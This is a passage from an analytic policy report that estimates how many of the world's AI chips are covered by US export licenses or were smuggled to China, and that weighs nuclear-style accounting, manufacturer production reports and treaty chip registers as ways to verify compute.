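The announced licenses for G42, Humain and Microsoft should be listed separately, because the figures for them don't come from BIS files. Together they cover 190,000 to 380,000 H100e, or 1 to 2 percent of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, when most of these licenses were new.

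The Gulf licenses and the approvals for China total 1.2 to 1.4 million H100e, or between 4 and 5 percent of the world's stock of AI chips in May 2026. This is only a partial count of US licenses, since BIS may have approved unannounced exports to other countries.

### The most that licenses could cover

The United States has 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, and chips there need no export license. Licensed deliveries could therefore cover at most 28 percent of the total, even if BIS required a license for every foreign destination and every exporter complied.

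Chinese-made chips lower the limit further. Huawei's output in late 2024 and 2025 had the computing power of roughly 600,000 H100s. Allowing for smaller Chinese designers raises the total to nearly 800,000, and adding half of the 1.1 million H100 equivalents projected for 2026 brings it to about 1.3 million by the end of June. Chinese-made chips were then about 4 percent of the world stock of about 31 million H100 equivalents, which lowers the limit to about 24 percent.

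With IFP's figure of roughly 75 percent for the American share, licenses could cover at most about 21 percent of chips. This limit is also falling. The United States received about 78 percent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, and Chinese designers are likely to supply a little under 4 percent of the year's total, so licenses could cover at most about 18 percent of new chips.

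The real limit is lower than any of these figures, because many countries can buy the chips without a license. It applies only to deliveries, not approvals, because BIS can approve more chips than companies ever ship.

If, based on the same data, 28 percent of the 28 million H100e sold by May 11 were outside the United States, the foreign stock was about 7.8 million H100e, and China's approvals equaled 12.5 percent of it. The range is about 9 to 17 percent if the American share was between 69 and 75 percent. The fact that the approved chips had not shipped matters more here, because adding them to the foreign stock lowers the central figure from 12.5 to 11 percent.

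The licensed chips that Nvidia had sold by late October made up about 1 percent of the AI chips outside the United States. Nearly all AI chips abroad are therefore absent from the public licensing figures. Most of them probably didn't need a license, and others may have licenses that BIS hasn't disclosed.

### Why the compliance share is out of reach

To calculate a compliance share, an analyst would need to know how many chips required a license on the day they were exported. Two identical servers in the same building could have had different license requirements if one arrived a month before a rule took effect. Customs records don't distinguish between such servers or show which shipments qualified for a license exception.

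A very rough calculation is possible for China alone. Smugglers had brought in an estimated 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, all of which should have had licenses. Nvidia had sold up to about 130,000 licensed H200s by October 2026, assuming the reported Chinese price. Licensed chips would then be about a sixth of the combined total, though the full ranges for smuggling and sales mean the share could be anywhere from 4 to 33 percent. Including chips smuggled in 2026 would lower the share, but there is no comparable estimate for that year. The result for China can't be applied to the whole world, because China is where BIS has refused the most exports and where smuggling is most profitable.

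The November rule is also about to increase the number of chips that need a license. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese firms used. The licensed share of the world's AI chips might not rise right away, though. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had instructions to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If they did, BIS could receive many applications in early 2027 while few chips ship.

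The new rule creates no record of most earlier deliveries, so its records will also take time to cover the region's chips. If a country's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, like the world's, 60 percent of its chips a year from now will have arrived after the rule (1 − 1/2.5). License records alone would cover less than 60 percent, because American-owned data centers file a report instead of a license application.

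### How the world share changes with each choice

The table starts from all the chips approved for China, measured in H100e, and the world stock at the end of 2025. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the stock. In the rows for chips sold and for the Gulf, they also reflect uncertainty about the number of licensed chips.

| Choice | Licensed chips | World total | World share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 980,000 H100e | 20 million H100e | 4.9% (4.1–6.1%) |
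| Count physical chips | 880,000 chips | 20 million chips | 4.4% |
| Retire all chips sold in 2022 and 2023 | 980,000 H100e | 18.4 million H100e | 5.3% (4.4–6.8%) |
| Count physical chips and retire the same ones | 880,000 chips | 16.8 million chips | 5.2% |
| Use the stock on May 11, 2026 | 980,000 H100e | 28 million H100e | 3.5% (2.9–4.3%) |
| Use the stock at the end of September 2026 | 980,000 H100e | 40 million H100e | 2.5% (2.0–3.0%) |
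| September stock, with AMD held to its estimated export cap | 620,000 H100e | 40 million H100e | 1.6% (1.3–1.9%) |
| September stock, counting only the H200s reported in Hong Kong | 600,000 H100e | 40 million H100e | 1.5% (1.2–1.8%) |
| September stock, counting only licensed chips that Nvidia sold | 60,000–146,000 H100e | 40 million H100e | 0.1–0.4% |
| Gulf licenses alone, end of 2025 | 190,000–380,000 H100e | 20 million H100e | 1–2% (0.8–2.4%) |

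Counting in H100e instead of physical chips changes the share little, because the licensed chips are about as fast as the average chip. Accounting for retired chips raises the share by less than one percentage point, even on the extreme assumption that every chip sold in 2022 and 2023 is out of use.

The difference between counting physical chips and counting computing power will change as newer chips make up more of the stock. If the chips sold in early 2026 averaged 2 H100e, the world had about 24 million physical chips on May 11. On that assumption, the approved chips were 3.7 percent of the world's chips but 3.5 percent of its computing power, so counting physical chips currently slightly overstates the licenses' importance.

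The choice of date has a larger effect. The same 980,000 H100e fall from 4.9 percent of the world stock at the end of 2025 to 2.5 percent nine months later. They will be about 2 percent at the end of 2026, when the stock should be about 50 million H100e. BIS would have to approve exports at an increasing rate to keep the licensed share of the world stock steady.

The choice between counting approvals and counting sales affects the fraction most. Approvals come to 2.5 percent of the September stock, and sales to between 0.1 and 0.4 percent.

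### Uncertain totals and closed files

The licensed share of the world's AI chips is uncertain because analysts can only estimate the world stock and because BIS doesn't publish its license files. The unpublished files cause more of this uncertainty than the stock estimates do. Even if analysts knew that the September stock was exactly 40 million H100e, they couldn't tell whether licensed deliveries to China were closer to 0.3 percent of it, as Nvidia's sales suggest, or 1.5 percent, as the Hong Kong report suggests. If BIS published its delivery records, analysts could estimate the share to within about a fifth in either direction, even with today's uncertainty about the stock.

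Even an unusually large disagreement about the total has less effect than that. Liang's data center figures imply a stock of 44 million H100e, compared with 31 million from sales data. Using the higher figure would reduce the approved chips' mid-2026 share from 3.2 to 2.2 percent.

Besides deliveries to China, the files could reveal how many chips BIS has approved for China since May 11, how many have reached the Gulf, and how many BIS has licensed for other countries. None of these numbers is public. Countries other than the United States and China had about 6 million H100e in mid-2026. If undisclosed licenses covered a sixth of those, the number of licensed chips in the calculation would double.

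Congress has had trouble getting this information too. In its *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023), the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that BIS had taken more than six months to answer a November 2020 request for licensing data, had then sent one small batch of documents, and had sent nothing since.

Opening the license files would reveal much less about how many chips exist. Estimates of the September stock range from 33 to 49 million H100e, a difference of about 16 times the computing power of all the chips approved for China. A government preparing a halt could know where every licensed chip is and still be unsure of the world total by millions of H100e.

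## Whether the unexplained remainder can reveal diverted chips

Most smuggled AI chips are already in the world total because they were first sold openly. For example, Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, the server maker sells servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and someone there sends them on to China. Nvidia reports revenue from the first sale, and Epoch AI bases its count on that revenue. Comparing factory output with sales can therefore expose undeclared chips, but not chips bought openly and then diverted. To find diverted chips, investigators have to compare what a particular company or country received with what it still has.

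CFO Dive describes the route that prosecutors allege in the largest US smuggling case. Brokers and customers in China arranged orders for servers from an American manufacturer. The manufacturer usually assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to a company in Southeast Asia. That company had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Until the repacking, the paperwork recorded a sale to a customer in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's records may not help much because, according to Tom's Hardware, it sells most of its data center chips through distributors and other intermediaries.

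### What a production check can find

Epoch AI calculates how much packaging Nvidia used from the number of chips Nvidia sold. If smugglers had moved a million of those chips to China, Nvidia would still have sold them, so the number of CoWoS wafers left over in 2025 would still be 84,000. Better packaging data would not reveal the smuggling either.

A remainder can, however, reveal a chip maker that analysts have not counted. For example, the memory that Samsung rushed to China in late 2024 was part of that quarter's unexplained supply. Chips stolen from a factory before their first sale would also be in the remainder. But all the known cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggling to China, involved middlemen.

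### Epoch AI's smuggling estimate

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. The first starts from indictments and news reports of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of that computing power. Epoch AI lowers the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

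The largest source of uncertainty is the share of diverted chips that reporters and investigators have found. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its low end is 10 percent, and it gives the high end as 80 percent in one place and 60 percent in another.

In a simplified version of the calculation, the estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detected. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, they add up to about 190,000 H100e, or 150,000 after subtracting 20 percent for inaccurate reports. The true total would then be about 600,000 if investigators detected 25 percent of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they detected 10 percent, and 250,000 if they detected 60 percent.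 Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method.

The second method estimates the market for smuggled chips inside China. Selling them there is legal, so dealers advertise, which lets reporters count them. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that a typical dealer sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers obtained from other sources. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

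Combining the two methods' estimates gives 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The methods use largely different evidence, so their rough agreement is somewhat reassuring. But both ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one median were twice the true figure.

Epoch AI's medians are higher than the earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which covers 2024, and by the publication ChinaTalk, which covers 2025:

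| | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

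The medians for the two years do not add up exactly to the median for both years combined, which is normal for skewed distributions. Epoch AI's estimate is 23 percent higher in chips but 47 percent higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes smugglers moved newer models. It thinks roughly half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the resale market from CNAS. CNAS (2025) described its estimate as an extrapolation from known cases, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024.

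Counts of physical chips are also easy to confuse with totals in H100 equivalents (H100e). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That figure is consistent with Epoch AI's count of physical chips, but it also nearly equals ChinaTalk's total in H100e, which represents fewer physical chips.

### Looking for 660,000 in a total of 20 million

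The smuggled chips were about 3 percent of the world stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The stock estimate could be wrong by about 4 million H100e in either direction, six times the amount smuggled. When Epoch AI corrected its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in March 2026, the total fell by about 0.7 million H100e, slightly more than the estimated amount smuggled.

Suppose inspectors tried to find the smuggled chips by subtraction. They would need an estimate of all the chips in the world and a separate estimate of all the chips at known, authorized locations. If both were exact, the difference would be 660,000 H100e. If both have errors, and the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is:

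margin of difference = √(margin of first estimate² + margin of second estimate²)

If each estimate has a 90 percent chance of being within 10 percent of the truth, the margins are about 2 million and 1.9 million H100e, and the margin of the difference is about 2.8 million. If no chips were missing, inspectors who investigated only gaps larger than 2.8 million would have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. But they would have a 95 percent chance of noticing a real gap only if it were at least twice the margin, or about 5.6 million H100e. That is more than eight times Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling and over three times the top of its range.

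To detect 660,000 H100e this reliably, inspectors would need a combined margin of 330,000, so each estimate would have to be accurate to within about 1.2 percent. The current margin for the world stock alone is about 20 percent. Even with a perfect count of the chips at known locations, inspectors could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 million H100e or more.

A given number of smuggled chips becomes even harder to detect as the total stock grows, because the range of the estimate widens. By September 2026, that range was 33 to 49 million H100e, twice as wide as nine months earlier.

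Starting from chips without a known owner is more promising. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten could not assign 4.5 million chips to an owner. If all 466,000 smuggled chips were in that group, they would make up about a tenth of it. But some may be missing from it, because a cloud company that bought chips and passed them on could still be listed as their owner.

### A balance for one company

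The calculation is much easier on a smaller scale, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. The figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's report. Nvidia visited the company's sites and catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000 unexplained. Epoch AI estimates their computing power at about 111,000 H100e, because most of them seem to be Blackwells.

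| | World, end of 2025 | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Total acquired | 20 million H100e | 136,000 chips |
| Smuggled or not found | 660,000 H100e | 50,000 chips |
| Share of the total | 3% | 37% |
| Smallest gap reliably detected if both counts are within 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 32,000 chips |

With the same 10 percent errors, the Megaspeed gap is large enough to detect, but the worldwide gap is not. Investigators looking into one company also have only a short list of places to search. The counts can be more accurate too, because customs records may name the importer and inspectors can count the hardware instead of dividing revenue by an assumed price.

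The two counts are comparable only if they cover the same chips on the same date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Malaysian trade records show at least 17,544 GB300s arriving in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed. If the 136,000 figure includes these chips and Nvidia's inspectors came before they arrived, they account for about a third of the gap.

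The sales count can be wrong too. Stanciuc relays Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia told US officials its partners had sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. If it was checking against a list that omitted 50,000 chips, finding 86,000 could have looked like a complete inventory. Outsiders noticed a gap because they had customs records that did not come from Nvidia.

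Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said it had counted every one. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the extra warehouses. Nvidia also told US officials that it had inspected the sites of eight data center operators, but two of them denied having any Megaspeed equipment.

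The claim that some of the chips went to China remains an allegation, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the company has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed and several other companies over suspected false declarations in server purchases. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and that the Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. In a joint statement on November 16, the two departments referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

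The law firm's inventory could settle whether the chips are missing only if it lists serial numbers and someone compares them with the sales records of Nvidia and its partners. A count of 136,000 chips alone would be less convincing, because Megaspeed could have bought other chips to replace missing ones.

### Finding the chips at the other end

A gap in one company's inventory does not show where the missing chips went. Reporters can sometimes work backwards from a chip they find in China. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300s to Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese server maker. This is strong evidence about that rack, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many others there are.

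Searches of trade documents for restricted chip models also find very few. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 450 chips, or roughly one for every thousand in Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and it thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

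Comparing two countries' trade records can capture shipments with no mention of Nvidia in their paperwork. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade, about 240 times the value of C4ADS's shipments. But the gap is weaker evidence that any particular server held restricted chips, since it could include ordinary servers or differences in how the two countries keep records.

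### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, named them as Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips with the combined computing power of 141,000 H100s.

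Converge Digest reports that prosecutors say about $510 million of the servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Even that amount would be hard to notice in worldwide sales, because it is only a little over 1 percent of Nvidia's Compute revenue for the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia's sales also included the chips whether or not the servers stayed in Southeast Asia.

The buyer was easier to check. Grunewald identifies it, from news reports, as a Bangkok firm called OBON. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Satellites should be able to spot a data center that size. Even without an estimate of world production, an official could have compared the orders with the buyer's buildings and power supply and asked where the servers were going.

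Visiting the buyer might not have revealed the diversion. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report that, according to the Justice Department, surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to remove labels from real servers and put them on dummies. An inspector who counted labels could have found a complete inventory after the real servers were gone. To rule this out, inspectors would have to open some of the servers or run a test computation on them.

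Courts have resolved only part of the case. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Fortune (2026) notes that prosecutors did not name Supermicro itself in the case.

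### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same kind of problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. For each plant and period, operators calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the book stock, which is how much should be there, and the last is the amount measured. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480, its book stock is 120. If it then measures 117, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken them, but they could also be stuck in the pipes, or the difference could be a measurement error.

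The IAEA therefore judges the difference against the error it expects. For plants that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, it expects a standard deviation of about 1 percent of the amount processed, or 80 kilograms at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year. The IAEA wants to be able to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might need. An annual balance at a large plant is too imprecise for this, even with accurate instruments and legal access, so inspectors also close balances more often and use cameras and seals.

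Finding 660,000 H100e in a world stock of 20 million would require the margin of 330,000 calculated earlier. That margin corresponds to a standard deviation of about 200,000, or 1 percent of the stock, which is about the IAEA's standard for plutonium plants. Chip analysts would have to reach that accuracy using revenue and estimated prices.

In one respect chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects that manufacturers can number. Plutonium in a processing plant is a liquid or powder that operators have to weigh and sample. A full count of numbered chips has no measurement error, so one missing chip out of 10,000 would be noticeable. Chips are more like sealed fuel assemblies, which nuclear inspectors count one by one. The errors in the world chip total come from estimating sales instead of counting chips.

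Countries under IAEA safeguards must declare their nuclear material and admit inspectors, and each new balance starts from the stock at the end of the last one. No agreement gives anyone the same rights over AI chips, and nobody has made a complete inventory from which to start a balance. In Megaspeed's case, reporters supplied the import count, and the other count came from inspections by Nvidia, which had sold the company many of its chips.

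Nuclear accounting also assumes that material has to leave a plant before someone can misuse it, but a company can use AI chips remotely from another country. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal before the November 2026 rule. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies could train models on chips in these data centers, and even a perfect inventory would show none missing. In a halt, though, inspectors would know from the inventory which buildings to visit to shut those chips down.

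## What production reports from manufacturers would add

TSMC, a few other packaging firms and the three main HBM makers already have most of the numbers that outsiders try to estimate. Reporting those numbers to a government or an international body would remove the largest errors in the world total for the chips covered. The reports would not show which data center a chip ended up in, and they would cover older chips only if the companies also handed over past records.

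### What the makers know

To manage production and billing, TSMC has to know how many wafers it starts for each customer, what share of the dies work, and how many good packages it ships. Outside packaging firms such as Amkor and ASE have the same figures for their own lines. The HBM makers know how many memory stacks they sell, what size they are, and who buys them.

| Figure | Who has it | What analysts use now |
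|---|---|---|
| Good packages shipped, by chip model | TSMC and other packaging firms | Chip revenue divided by an assumed price |
| CoWoS wafers processed, by customer | TSMC | A straight line between analysts' year-end capacity figures |
| Logic wafers started, and die yield | TSMC | Revenue divided by an assumed price per wafer, and a yield of 50 to 85 percent |
| HBM stacks shipped, by size and customer | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | One company's revenue divided by its market share, then by a price per gigabyte |
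| Finished chips in stock | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | The value of inventory divided by an estimated unit cost |

The most useful figure manufacturers could report is the number of working packages, because each one is an accelerator. A package count would have replaced the wide range in Epoch AI's B300 estimate with a single number, although the delay between packaging and sale would still have to be accounted for. It would also have prevented the overcount of Amazon's Trainium2.

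The other figures would mainly serve as checks. Suppose TSMC reports 1 million good B200s and a packaging yield of 95 percent. It must have started about 1.05 million packages, which used 8.4 million memory stacks at eight per chip. If the memory makers report delivering 9.5 million stacks for B200s, and no company's stocks have grown, about 1.1 million stacks are unaccounted for, enough for another 130,000 chips. Companies in different countries would have to coordinate false reports to hide those chips.

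TSMC may know that it delivered a package to a server factory for Nvidia, but not which data center later bought the server. Finding the chips therefore requires a separate register of owners and locations.

### The questions IFP proposes

An appendix to IFP's March 2026 paper lists questions that BIS could ask license applicants and their suppliers to test whether exports to China displace chips for US buyers. The answers would include several of the figures above:

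- **Applicants such as Nvidia:** How many of these chips do you have in the United States, and how many are in production? What are your current orders, with quantities, prices and delivery dates? How do delivery times compare with those of the past 24 months? Is your contracted capacity fully committed?
- **TSMC:** What are the utilization rates for the process node and the type of CoWoS this chip uses? By how much does demand exceed capacity? How many wafers can you start on this node each month, and how much of that capacity will you convert to newer nodes? Would other US customers use the capacity if this order did not?
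- **HBM makers:** Is your capacity for this type of memory fully committed for the next 12 months? What share of customer demand can you meet?

Applicants can't see other companies' supply, so IFP marks the questions that BIS would have to ask TSMC and the memory makers. When an applicant can't provide information, IFP suggests that BIS consider whether the uncertainty itself weighs against approval.

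The utilization rate would help most in counting world chip production. If TSMC could process 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month and was using 95 percent of that capacity, it processed 123,500 a month. Analysts could then tell whether capacity not matched to known customers was idle or used for unknown ones, which they can't do for the 84,000 unmatched wafers in 2025.

IFP did not design the list for counting chips, and it omits yields and the number of packages TSMC has shipped to each customer. BIS would also get answers only when someone applied for a license, and would probably keep them confidential. Asking how many good packages of each accelerator TSMC shipped in each quarter since 2022 would improve a count more than all the other questions.

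### Registers in proposed AI agreements

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have proposed much broader reporting. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a system in which governments would tell an international organization the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would also have to declare the machines that make the chips. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes that an international non-profit keep the chip register.

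Baker takes one method of checking such a register from the researcher Shavit. Inspectors pick identifiers at random from a data center's list, and the operator has to show them those chips. The sample can be small. If 5 percent of the listed chips were missing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But sampling can't reveal a chip that nobody listed, so chips have to be registered at the factory.

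Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They consider a list of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary, and they expect existing chips to be a challenge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement whose first phase would give each leading chip a unique ID and require producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have inspectors compare a chip registry with factory output logs, customs documents and cloud companies' purchases. This would combine counts that outside analysts now have to make separately.

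The most detailed clauses are in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster above 16 H100e, listing the type, number and location of its chips and their serial numbers where available. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would monitor production from the making of logic dies and HBM through packaging and assembly, then track the chips until they were installed in a registered cluster. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

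The treaty's technical body would also have to authorize and track every sale, including domestic sales. In principle, its records would cover all new chips in member countries, even the many that don't need a US export license.

### The cost of starting late

Suppose a register covers only chips made after it begins. If the world stock grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires any chips, the unregistered share after t years is:

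unregistered share = 1 ÷ gᵗ

The table shows how much this depends on growth. The fourth row assumes that the register begins at the end of 2026 with a stock of 50 million H100e, and that annual sales then stay at this year's level of about 30 million.

| Growth after the register begins | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6% |
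| Stock doubles each year | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Stock grows 1.5 times a year | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| Annual sales stay flat | 63% | 45% | 36% |
| Production stops | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fast growth would lower the share of chips that are unregistered, but the 50 million H100e that existed before the register would still be unregistered two years later, except for chips that had failed or that inspectors had found. If the register began a year later, at the end of 2027, about 125 million H100e would predate it.

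A halt in production could also stop the unregistered share of chips from falling. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets its council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If production stopped one year after the register began, 40 percent of the stock would be unregistered and would remain so until inspectors found it. The draft therefore requires countries to locate existing chips as well as new ones.

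Manufacturers could solve part of this problem by reporting past production. Records going back only to January 2024 would cover about 97 percent of the computing power in the stock at the end of 2026. Governments would then know fairly precisely how many chips existed. Owners would still have to declare where their chips were, and inspectors would search for any that were made but not declared.

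### How large a gap would matter

Five percent of the world stock at the end of 2025 was about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at that time for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
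| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

An inventory that found 95 percent of the world's computing power could have missed as much computing power as Meta's AI lab was using. By the end of 2026, 5 percent of the world's total will be about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, more than OpenAI had a year earlier.

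A secret project could also do more training with the same chips, because it would have no customers to serve. About half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and training in 2025, or roughly 870,000 H100e if the same split held at the end of the year. The estimate of OpenAI's total computing power is fairly solid, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives it from the electrical power OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from cloud spending gives a similar total of 1.64 million H100e.

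Under a strict halt, a far smaller gap would matter. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less computation than developers used for leading open models in 2025. They calculate that 100,000 H100e could reach that limit in under three hours, 10,000 in a little over a day and 1,000 in 12 days. A thousand H100e is 0.002 percent of a stock of 50 million. To detect a gap that small, inspectors would need serial numbers, because ordinary breakage and shipping delays would cause larger discrepancies in production totals even if every factory reported honestly.

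### Objections and replies

Chip companies closely guard their yields, prices and customer orders. Investors would also value current package counts, because they could use them to predict Nvidia's revenue before it sold the chips. Companies could reduce the risk by reporting the number of good packages without prices, and the agency receiving the reports could publish only totals, a few months late. Scher and colleagues propose letting foreign inspectors check samples of sales records instead of reading all of them.

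Baker and colleagues argue that declaring who owns chips is less sensitive than declaring how the chips are used, because usage details could expose an AI company's models and algorithms. Baker notes that nearly all countries agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This precedent is more convincing for disclosing data center locations than for disclosing factory data, which competitors of TSMC or SK Hynix could use directly.

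Companies might also file false reports, perhaps under pressure from their governments. Comparing memory with packages would catch some of these, but a factory could evade this check by reporting working chips as failures. If it started 10 million packages and 98 percent worked, but it claimed 95 percent, it could hide 300,000 chips while its use of memory and wafers matched its reports. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects too. Scher and colleagues' draft treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and the same rule could apply inside factories. Baker suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines, tracking purchases of materials and checking everything that leaves the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds inventory audits and interviews with employees.

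Jurisdiction may be a harder problem. Micron and Nvidia are American, but TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. BIS could refuse licenses when foreign suppliers don't answer its questions, but this gives it little leverage over the many chips that need no license. Regular reports on all production would probably require cooperation from the Taiwanese and South Korean governments.

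Taiwan's political status would also make it difficult for Taiwan to join a treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. That shows inspections are legally possible, but not that Taiwan would open its most important industry to a body in which China would have a veto under their draft.

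Reporting could also push production toward companies that don't report. Extending the requirement to Intel, Samsung and the outside packaging firms would cover the known alternatives to TSMC's packaging. Baker proposes looking for secret factories by using satellite images, monitoring equipment and material suppliers, and inspecting suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues think the supply chain would be hard to copy secretly, partly because it depends on ASML's lithography machines.

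China's separate supply chain is publicly known, but production reports would cover it only if Chinese factories took part. Without them, reports from other manufacturers could still cover about 96 percent of the computing power sold this year. The missing 1.1 million H100e would be nearly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.
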